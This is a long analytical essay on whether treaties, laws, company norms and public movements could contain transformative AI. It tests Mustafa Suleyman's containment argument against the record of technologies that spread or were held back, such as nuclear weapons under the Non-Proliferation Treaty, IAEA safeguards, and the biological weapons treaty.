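# Can treaties, laws, company norms and public movements contain transformative AI? A comparison with earlier technologies

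## What containing a general-purpose technology means

Containing a technology means keeping it under a society's control through a combination of technical, legal, cultural and political means. Governments, scientists, companies and campaigners have tried to do this with weapons, industrial chemicals, power stations and genetic engineering, with very uneven results. In the 2020s the debate turned to artificial intelligence (AI). Many people in the field expect AI to become transformative, meaning it would change economies and societies about as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did, and some of them fear it could also do catastrophic damage.

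Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and now heads Microsoft AI, has made one of the most prominent cases for containing AI. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with the technology journalist Michael Bhaskar, and in a January 2024 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, he argued that AI will spread as the printing press and the engine did, and that societies can keep control of it only by combining treaties and laws with a changed culture in technology companies and a mass public movement. Most of his evidence is historical, so his argument depends heavily on the record of earlier technologies.

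AI is both a general-purpose technology and a dual-use technology, which helps explain why it is hard to control. A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that makes further inventions possible. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out these criteria in 1995, and Jovanovic and Rousseau later used them to compare electricity with information technology. A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also uses the term more broadly, for technologies with both beneficial and harmful applications. Cryptography and nuclear technology are standard examples. A government that gives up a poison gas loses little else, but one that restricts a technology most industries use loses a little in each of them, which gives many firms and ministries a reason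 to object.

### Suleyman's argument

Suleyman (2024), in *Containment for AI*, starts from what he calls a "seemingly immutable law": every foundational technology becomes cheaper and easier to use, and therefore spreads. In the 1440s Europe had one printing press, Gutenberg's in Mainz. Fifty years later it had around 1,000. Carl Benz built the first practical automobile in 1885 and had sold 69 cars eight years later. A little over a century on, the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines, in everything from lawnmowers to container ships. (The first figure is for cars and the second is for engines of every kind, but the direction is hardly in doubt.) The book extends the pattern to 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, beginning with fire.

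Inventors also lose control of what they invent. In a book passage that his publisher reprinted as *From the Page* (2025), Suleyman notes that Edison meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and that refrigerator makers did not intend to damage the ozone layer. Wider access brings more unplanned uses, some of them harmful. Suleyman calls nuclear weapons "a very partial and uneasy exception" to the rule that technologies spread, because thousands of warheads are still deployed and there have been many accidents and near misses.

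Suleyman then argues that AI will follow the same course, only faster. In their review of *The Coming Wave* for the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) identify four features he relies on. AI is useful for almost everything; it improves unusually fast; it is asymmetric, meaning a small group can use it to do damage that once took an army or a large industry; and it acts with growing autonomy. Suleyman makes the same claims about synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, which he treats as the other half of the coming wave.

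He concludes from this that regulation is necessary but will not be enough. A law binds people within one country, but the technology operates in laboratories, firms, homes and foreign states. He therefore wants mechanisms at every level that reinforce each other. The book proposes ten steps: safety research on the scale of the Apollo programme; audits of safety measures; slower development to buy time, perhaps through export controls; critics who learn to build the technology themselves; companies with new forms of ownership and a purpose besides profit; governments with their own technical capacity; international treaties; a culture of caution among technologists; public movements; and coherence among all of these.

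Suleyman uses containment to mean keeping the technology safe and under control while people go on using it, with the ability "at the limit" to say no. The word recalls George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed containing the Soviet Union, but Suleyman has no rival power in view and borrows only the idea of a long effort on many fronts. He also does not mean sealing an AI system inside a computer, although he thinks some things, such as rogue AI malware or an engineered pathogen, do need to be sealed off.

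If the law of spread were immutable, nobody could contain anything, yet the book has one chapter called "Containment Is Not Possible" and another called "Containment Must Be Possible". Suleyman admits the contradiction and calls it the most honest assessment of the situation. The more workable reading is that technologies spread unless people make a sufficient effort to prevent it. His essay supports this reading when it describes uncontrolled proliferation as "the default". This is a weaker claim than a law, and the historical record can count against it.

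### Ban, limit on spread, limit on harm

Whether containment succeeds depends partly on which of three goals it has. A ban aims to stop anyone from building the technology, a limit on spread aims to keep the number of holders small, and a limit on harm aims to keep the holders, however many, from doing much damage with it. Suleyman's book defines containment as the ability to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies" at any stage, which covers all three goals.

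Suleyman's historical examples are much narrower than his definition. Counting presses and engines shows that people failed to limit their spread, or never tried, but it is very little evidence about harm. Cars spread to nearly every country, and governments then required driving licences, seat belts and crash tests, in many places decades after cars had arrived. Aircraft are an even better example, because regulators limited crashes while airliners spread around the world. In a September 2023 interview for Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, he himself named today's "unbelievably safe" aircraft as a success of containment and credited an extremely strict licensing regime.

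He holds nuclear weapons to a stricter standard. States have used them in only one war and have cut their arsenals well below 1980s levels, but he still declines to call them contained because of the accidents and because more states keep trying to build them. Both judgements may be reasonable, but they rest on different tests. If limiting harm is enough, societies have contained some of their most widespread technologies, including aviation, which would not count as contained if the test were limiting spread.

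Whether it is enough to limit AI's harms, as with aviation, depends on the harm in question. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, points out that the risks of most past technologies grew with how much people built. For someone worried about nuclear waste, for example, two power plants are about twice as bad as one. Regulators could tolerate some failures and learn from them. But a single powerful AI system might pose a global risk, in which case a safety regime as effective as nuclear power's would still be inadequate. Limiting harm looks like a sensible goal for fraud, disinformation or lost jobs, which are among the dangers Suleyman lists. But for a system that could do irreparable damage the first time it failed, limiting harm would in practice require that few people or none build it.

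The goals also differ in how late governments can pursue them. Governments can add safety rules after a technology has become widespread, as they did with cars, but by then it is hard to limit its spread. *The Closing Window* (2026) applies this to the specialised chips that run AI. Most of them are in American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing quickly, and governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they all came to agree that they needed to. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows how many chips in how many places would be too many, so its recommendation to act early is a precaution and is not based on a measured deadline.

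### Does everything spread?

The law of spread has a selection problem. Spreading to most sectors is the first of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's criteria, so a technology stopped early could never have qualified as general-purpose. "Foundational" has much the same problem, because people use the word for technologies that turned out to matter, and a list of those will include few that failed to spread. A study of whether societies can hold technologies back must also look for the ones that were stopped.

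In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, often when contemporaries thought them inevitable. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, known as "death dust". Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of a national computer network. In England, investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed the mills. Maas's longlist has about 160 candidates, though he says many of them need much more analysis.

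Maas also argues that such cases are easy to overlook because people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties better than machines that nobody built. Historians who do notice an unbuilt machine tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that states would otherwise have raced to build it. That assumption is sometimes right. Maas accepts that perceived cost or impracticality decided a number of his cases, and that infighting or political instability decided others. He finds real concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure in only "a few cases".

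That admission matters, and so does the kind of technology on the list. Most of the abandoned projects were weapons or state schemes with a single customer who could cancel them. The cases closest to a general-purpose technology were delayed rather than abandoned. Electric cars had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, lost it, and came back about a century later. The Soviet Union did not build its network, but others built the internet. Maas's cases show that not every promising technology gets built on schedule, but they include no clear example of a technology with uses across the whole economy that the world considered and permanently rejected.

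Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, looked for cases where more money was at stake. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), she lists technologies that she guesses have substantial economic value but that people pursue much more slowly than they could because of concerns about safety or ethics. The list includes nuclear energy, fracking, human cloning, genetically modified food, geoengineering and much medical research. American regulators, for example, barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also argues more generally that economic pressure is limited. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year and no one was trying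 to hold the work back.

AI Impacts then examined three such cases closely. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which someone could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology and held back because of harms that would have fallen on others. The estimates in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* are large, if rough:

| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone |
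|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere) | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 |

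Korzekwa, drawing on case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger, attributes much of the restraint to social norms. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of medical ethics would have lost its standing as well as its approval. He adds that regulators had more reason to refuse than to approve, because people blame them for approving something harmful and rarely for refusing something good. Restraint could also reinforce itself. From around 1970, rules and protests led firms to build fewer nuclear plants, so the industry learned less about building them cheaply, and high costs then discouraged further plants. But norms that rest on a small community can also break down quickly. Climate scientists treated geoengineering as taboo until the editor of a major journal broke with the others in 2006, and the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

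Korzekwa's main doubt is about how much the people who held back stood to gain. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everyone a little, but utilities can't charge for it. Faster COVID vaccines would have saved many lives without necessarily earning their makers much more money. The temptation to proceed may therefore have been far smaller than the total value to society. Korzekwa expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering.

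*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that efforts to prevent a technology's development will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages. It claims that physics and economics largely determine the order in which humanity discovers technologies. For example, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same process for smelting aluminium on different continents in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The essay answers the standard counterexamples by arguing that countries could turn away from nuclear power because coal, gas and hydropower supplied electricity at nearly the same price. It also argues that human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage, so one generation of abstinence is weak evidence that such a technology can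 be contained.

The people who wrote the essay have a stake in its argument. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate jobs, and they end by inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Believing that a technology is inevitable can help make it so, by persuading people that holding back is pointless. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and the point about substitutes seems right. But simultaneous invention is weaker evidence than it looks. It suggests that somebody will soon build the first telephone, but not how many people will own one or under what rules. The argument also risks being circular, because once the essay has set aside technologies that have substitutes and those that are slow to bring benefits, few are left to test the claim on.

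Erdil and Besiroglu are more cautious on this point in an earlier paper, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They describe how England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but failed to meaningfully slow the spread of its industries abroad. They consider the historical record sparse, however, because few technologies have been capable of raising output tenfold. They find that regulation may delay AI's economic effects, but see no compelling reason to be confident that the delay would last several decades.

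The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. Barnett and his co-authors accept that societies can delay and regulate a technology, and deny only that they can forgo a transformative one. Maas says that the features that helped restrain past technologies, such as long, expensive development with no profitable product along the way, or control by a single institution, are weak or absent in AI. The value of a delay remains in dispute. Grace complains that people in AI safety treat any pause that cannot last forever as if it lasted no time at all. Suleyman's third step is meant only to gain time, and a few years might be enough for that. This work offers several precedents for temporary limits on a technology's spread and for lasting limits on its harm, but no close precedent for a permanent ban on general AI.

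### Who would do the containing?

Even if containment is possible in principle, someone has to carry it out. Mitcham and Fuchs (2024), in *AI's Wave*, a review for *Issues in Science and Technology*, observe that Suleyman constantly writes about what "we" must do, but uses the word variously for the book's two authors, AI researchers, the West and all of humanity. There is no such "we" that could make decisions. Suleyman concedes this in the book ("there is no functional 'we' here") and proposes to build one. The reviewers accept that legislation in Europe and the United States can be seen as an attempt at the steps he proposes on government and treaties. But they doubt that either power could set rules for the world, or that any conceivable institution could detect and stop a dangerous project wherever it arose.

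Mitcham and Fuchs also reject the comparison with Apollo. The economist Richard Nelson once contrasted putting a man on the moon with lifting people out of poverty. The moon landing was very hard, but everyone could agree on what success looked like and one agency could pursue it. Poverty involves parties who disagree about the goal itself, and Mitcham and Fuchs place an international AI safety programme in that class. Their objection seems strong against the international programme, which needs rival governments to act on what the research finds. It seems weaker against the research itself, because finding out whether an AI system behaves as its makers intended is at least partly an engineering problem, and money can help with it.

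Khooshabeh and Underwood raise a related objection. They read Suleyman as relying on a stronger nation-state, which they think contradicts his own diagnosis, since no state can contain alone what almost anyone can use. Cooperation on the necessary scale would require states to surrender some sovereignty. Any effective coalition would also have to include the leading AI companies. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of Maas's later book on global AI governance, notes that states keep formidable powers to coerce and regulate, while these companies increasingly control the expertise and infrastructure on which governance depends.

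The harshest verdict comes from Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force, who reviewed *The Coming Wave* for Air University's *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. He calls most if not all of the ten steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of the bureaucracy and cost they would involve. He also complains that Suleyman undermines his own appeal by describing earlier attempts that failed, such as the Ottoman Empire's restrictions on printing. Suleyman concedes much of this. By Worley's account, he acknowledges that the effort is close to impossible and offers the steps as a start to the conversation, and in *Foreign Affairs* he calls containment a "first critical step", not a final answer. But Worley objects to the cost and bureaucracy without examining any case in which states or firms accepted them. There are several such cases, and they differ enormously in what people had to do or give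 up. We can compare them by asking five questions.

1. What did people try to restrain, and was the goal a ban, a limit on spread or a limit on harm?
2. Who had to agree? A handful of firms or laboratories may manage what 190 governments cannot.
3. How could the others see a breach? Someone who starts to build a nuclear power plant soon attracts notice, whereas, as Korzekwa remarks, a data centre that is training an AI model may look just like one that is updating a search engine.
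4. What did a breach cost the party that committed it, in penalties, lost trade or lost reputation?
5. What happened, for how long, and did the restraint cause it? Some of Maas's abandoned projects would probably have died without any restraint at all, because they were too expensive or did not work.

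## Nuclear weapons: a treaty with inspections

In March 1946, seven months after Hiroshima, a State Department committee finished the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, one of the first plans for controlling nuclear weapons and the most ambitious. It drew on the work of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls it the most detailed proposal for international control produced in the United States. The committee assumed that inspections would not be enough, so it proposed a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, which would own all the raw material for bombs and carry out every dangerous activity itself, from mining uranium to making bomb fuel. States would keep their own research and power stations, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" so that nobody could make a weapon from it.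 People at the time believed this was technically possible, but it is not. The Authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no state gained a decisive lead if the arrangement collapsed, and the United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress found him acceptable. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN's Atomic Energy Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). By then he had changed the plan. He left mining and refining to private industry, under inspection. He also removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters and promised violators "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack. The original report had relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement, according to Los Alamos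 National Laboratory. On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, with each country punishing violations under its own law. At the final vote in December, ten countries supported Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

The two governments disagreed most obviously about who should go first. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, at a stage when the United States would have given up almost nothing and could still walk away. Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, since it required the Americans to disarm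 early. Stalin also opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have satisfied Washington without looking like a mortal threat to Moscow. (This trade-off between transparency and security recurs in many other arms negotiations.)

Neither side wanted a deal much either. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and many American officials thought their monopoly would last for years. In 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes, and that better-informed policymaking would probably not have prevented it. They add that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.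 Even the quarrel over the veto probably made little difference, because the only real sanction against a violator would have been the threat of war. The American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

### Three inspections or seven

By 1963 four states had the bomb, and negotiators were pursuing the much smaller goal of ending nuclear tests. Verification was again the difficulty. Instruments could detect a test in the atmosphere from a great distance, but a small underground test looked much like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted the right to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviet Union had resisted inspections and then accepted them in principle, but it offered three a year and the United States asked for seven.

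In *The President's News Conference* (Kennedy, 1963), the president called this progress and said he would keep trying, though he admitted that his hopes had dimmed. He also reminded reporters that two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve any treaty, which limited how far he could lower the number of inspections he asked for. The two sides never agreed on a number. That August they and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where inspectors weren't needed, and they went on testing underground for nearly three decades. A treaty against all tests followed only in 1996, and it has still not entered into force. Both governments had accepted inspections in 1963, but they gave up on a full ban while still four inspections a year apart, though that difference was probably not the only obstacle.

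Kennedy said at the same news conference that he persisted because he was "haunted by the feeling" that without success there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25.

### The bargain and the inspectors

Governments signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in 1968, and it took effect in 1970. Its main goal is to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* describes two classes of member. Five recognised nuclear states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) agree to work toward disarmament and to help the others acquire peaceful nuclear technology. The others promise never to seek nuclear weapons. Many of them thought this unfair from the start, and Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed". But the treaty required far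 less than Baruch had proposed. States kept their own reactors and mines, and the strongest powers did not have to give up anything immediately.

The treaty relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in Vienna in 1957, to check that members without weapons keep their promise. Its checks are called safeguards, and they begin with a declaration. A state lists its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and gives the agency the design of each plant. After that, the method is close to auditing a warehouse. Suppose that a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships out 80. It should then hold 520. If a physical count finds 518, two kilograms are missing from the books, and the operator has to explain why. In general:

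material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Inspectors check the records by counting items, weighing them and taking samples. Between visits, cameras record what happens around the material, and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has opened a container. Cameras and seals matter most at large plants, where even a small percentage error in measurement can amount to a lot of material. A plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within one per cent has a margin of error of 80 kilograms, enough for many bombs. The agency sets its targets by the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, which for plutonium is only several kilograms. It also considers how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon, because it needs to detect missing material before the state can finish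 a bomb.

*What Is Safeguards Effectiveness* lists three things that help make an agreement viable: the ability to detect a significant violation, detecting it in time, and the response. Under the NPT, the response is the weakest of the three. The IAEA's 35-government board can find a state in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council. The same five nuclear powers hold vetoes there, so the veto that Baruch tried to abolish still protects a violator that one of them supports.

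The inspectors' worst failure was in Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq, an NPT member, had been secretly working on a bomb, partly at a site they visited regularly. They had been checking the material Iraq declared and had little power to look for anything else. In response, the agency's board adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it must report on much more, including uranium mines, fuel-related research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. They must also admit inspectors at short notice to places outside the declared plants, where the inspectors can take swabs to detect traces of enriched uranium. But each state decides whether to accept the protocol.

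### Nine states instead of twenty-five

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, five more than when Kennedy spoke. China tested its first bomb in 1964, before the treaty existed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it. North Korea joined, cheated and left. No other state withdrew in the treaty's first half-century. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. That is a good record, although states determined to have a bomb had an obvious reason to stay out.

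Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran all broke their safeguards obligations while they were members of the treaty, with very different consequences. Ford, a former American official responsible for non-proliferation, recounts that North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993 after inspectors caught it doing undeclared work with plutonium. It suspended the withdrawal just before it took effect, then left for good in January 2003, after American officials confronted it with evidence of secret uranium enrichment. It has since tested several weapons and built intercontinental missiles. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* points out that scholars mostly judge the NPT by whether new nuclear states appear. By that test, the treaty plainly failed in North Korea. The failure was in the response to the breach. Other governments knew about it a decade before North Korea left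 and more than a decade before its first test, but neither sanctions nor negotiations stopped the programme.

Iran has stayed in the treaty. The IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement, and the United States and Israel bombed nuclear facilities that were under safeguards. A government comparing the two cases might well conclude that leaving early and finishing the bomb is safer than remaining a member under suspicion. That conclusion would be crude, since the two countries are very different, but it is dangerous for a treaty that relies on states admitting inspectors.

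The world's arsenals also shrank, from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 in the mid-2020s. The NPT contributed only a little to this decline. Most of the cuts came from treaties between Washington and Moscow and from the end of the Cold War, with some pressure from protest movements such as the American campaign for a nuclear freeze.

### How much of this is due to the treaty?

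Kennedy's figure of 25 nuclear states is a poor baseline for judging the treaty, because he was describing a fear while arguing for a test ban. We can't know how many states would have built bombs without the NPT. New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* argues that other forces may have held proliferation back more than the treaty did. Alliances are the best candidate. West Germany, Japan and South Korea all had the industry for a bomb and a dangerous neighbour, but they also had an American promise of protection, and in the 1970s Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop weapons work. Cost mattered too, because building a bomb took a large industrial effort, which was also hard to hide. One historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite estimates that the first Soviet bomb programme cost even more than the American one.

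Statistical studies disagree on whether the NPT reduces proliferation. Of 13 earlier quantitative studies that Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu collected, six found less proliferation among NPT members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that the effect is hard to measure because states choose whether to join. Some never wanted a bomb and lost nothing by signing. Others wanted one but signed under pressure, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then held them back. In a third group, leaders who wanted nuclear weapons inherited a treaty that their predecessors had signed, and felt that leaving would draw too much attention. The treaty changed behaviour only in the last two groups, but all three look the same in the data because every government has a reason to say it never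 wanted the bomb.

Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then compared members with otherwise very similar non-members. They estimated that a state had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year outside the NPT and a 1.14 per cent chance inside it. If those risks stayed constant, about half of the non-members would have started a programme within ten years, compared with about one in nine members.

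CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far but does not regard it as proof. Researchers can match countries only on things they can measure, and they cannot measure a secret wish for a bomb. There are also few cases, so reclassifying one or two programmes can change a result. However, hidden differences between members and non-members would have to be quite large to reverse the study's finding. The NPT seems to have reduced proliferation, though probably by less than the raw ratio of six to one suggests.

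The effects of the treaty and the alliances are also hard to separate because each made the other more useful. An American guarantee reduced Japan's need for a bomb, while inspections gave South Korea information about Japan's use of its reactors that the guarantee did not. The superpowers' backing also mattered. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once Washington and Moscow could each destroy the other and both wanted to keep the number of nuclear states small.

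### The end of the limits on Russia and the United States

That shared interest also led to limits on the superpowers' own arsenals, which are no longer in force. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and allowed each side to inspect the other's bases. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

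New START, the last treaty limiting the US and Russian nuclear arsenals, took effect in 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not (NTD, *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*, 2026). On-site inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries with no limits on their stockpiles for the first time in decades (Sobhan, *New START*, 2026).

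Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, though without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, apparently did not answer before the treaty ran out. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* notes that he has since said he wants wider talks that include China. China, which is building up its forces, refuses, saying that the country with the largest arsenal should disarm first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that Washington and Moscow have agreed to keep talking, but predicts that both will deploy more weapons whatever they agree. The US government is also less able to negotiate because it has cut the budgets of several offices that would do the work.

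The members of the NPT met in New York in the spring of 2026 for the treaty's review conference, held roughly every five years. It ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row after 2015 and 2022. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) traces the breakdown largely to a draft paragraph under which Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping the paragraph. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on Iranian facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called the outcome "disastrous for this regime".

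The disagreement over Iran drew attention away from an older one over disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognised nuclear powers, who agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both their resistance and the Iran war. The treaty is still in force, and its inspections do not depend on a conference document. But the states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections partly in exchange for progress on disarmament, and that progress has largely stopped, as have the treaties that recorded it. The next conference is due in 2031.

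### Is AI anything like a nuclear weapon?

People who write about AI policy often draw on this history, and the best-known example is the proposal for an "IAEA for AI". Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Some compare AI chips to plutonium and enriched uranium, as a scarce input that governments could track. One adapts nuclear deterrence theory, suggesting that states might restrain each other by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects.

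Critics of the analogy object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI is a general-purpose one. AI is also digital, hard to detect and built mostly by private companies. Experts disagree about its dangers, whereas nobody disputed the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe, who think the comparison worth making, add several other differences. In the 1940s the economic value of nuclear technology was still unclear, so restraint cost industry little. Extra warheads also lose much of their strategic value once a country is sure it can retaliate after an attack, which helped rivals accept a limit. There is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. A few differences are more encouraging. For example, today's great powers know far more about each other than Truman and Stalin did.

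Hatz defends the analogy by arguing that much of its value does not depend on how similar AI is to nuclear weapons. The analogy gives analysts a vocabulary for arms races and deterrence, makes it possible to discuss radical proposals, and provides warnings. For example, Toby Ord's study of the wartime bomb project found that Soviet spies obtained its secrets despite extreme security. Ord infers that an AI developer should not count on a secret lead to give it time for last-minute safety work. Hatz also considers it useful to find out that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

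This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not answer the critics' main objection, which is to copying nuclear institutions. That does require the technologies to be similar, above all in what inspectors can see. Safeguards work by counting a material that is rare, hard to make and measurable to within a small error, and a state must explain any shortfall. Inspectors could count AI chips in much the same way, but they could not learn from the count what the chips were computing. The political conditions also differ. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. Washington and Moscow took more than two decades after Hiroshima to reach that point with nuclear weapons, and by then five states had them.

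## Biological and chemical weapons: one ban without inspections, one with them

For most of the twentieth century, governments treated poison gas and germ warfare as a single problem. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of both in war but let states keep making and storing them. In the late 1960s Britain proposed separate treaties because it expected a ban on biological weapons to be easier to negotiate. The Soviet Union objected at first but agreed in 1971. The two resulting treaties have nearly the same aim and members, but only the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors. Comparing them is about as close to a controlled experiment as arms control usually allows, although the treaties were made two decades apart and the Cold War ended in between.

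The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of biological weapons, and was the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. Members promise to destroy any stocks and to pass laws that bind their own citizens. Since 1987 they have also promised to report each year on their laboratories, defence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. Nobody is responsible for checking these reports. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may hold a veto. The treaty had no permanent staff until 2006, when members set up a support office with three full-time employees.

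### Fifty thousand people in secret

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and, with the United States and Britain, took charge of its official documents. In 1973 it founded Biopreparat, which officially worked on medicines and vaccines but secretly developed weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) puts its workforce at more than 50,000. Biopreparat stockpiled enormous quantities of anthrax and smallpox and prepared some of its weapons for intercontinental missiles.

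In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. American officials suspected an accident at a weapons plant, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the treaty offered no way to find out who was right. The scale of the Soviet weapons programme became clear only when two of its senior scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik to Britain in 1989 and Ken Alibek to the United States in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to exchange visits to laboratories, but the visits stopped within a few years, before any outsider had seen the main military sites. Moscow had cheated for almost two decades, and it faced some embarrassment but no formal penalty.

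Wasil and colleagues attribute the failure to detect the programme to the treaty's reliance on self-reporting. That is probably right, but inspectors might also have missed it. Biopreparat had a civilian cover, and nuclear inspectors had missed Iraq's secret bomb programme. However, UN inspectors did uncover Iraq's biological weapons programme in the 1990s, partly by showing that the country had imported far more laboratory supplies than it could account for. But they had sweeping powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated state, and no government would accept those voluntarily.

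### The protocol that Washington rejected

Members began negotiating an inspection protocol in 1995. After six and a half years the chairman, Tibor Toth of Hungary, proposed a 218-page compromise that would have required states to declare certain facilities and admit visitors to some of them. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that his government could not support the text "even with changes".

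His speech, which the State Department's information service (USINFO) published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), gave several reasons. States would declare an almost random selection of the relevant facilities, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those. Most visits would be to countries with large biological industries, which were the least likely to be cheating. Inspectors might learn commercial secrets, since even a plant's capacity reveals how large a market its owner expects. They might also learn how the United States planned to defend itself against biological attack. Rivals could make false accusations that a company could disprove only by revealing more. Mahley also doubted that the Senate would ratify the protocol, and he objected that some delegations wanted members to abolish their export controls once it took effect.

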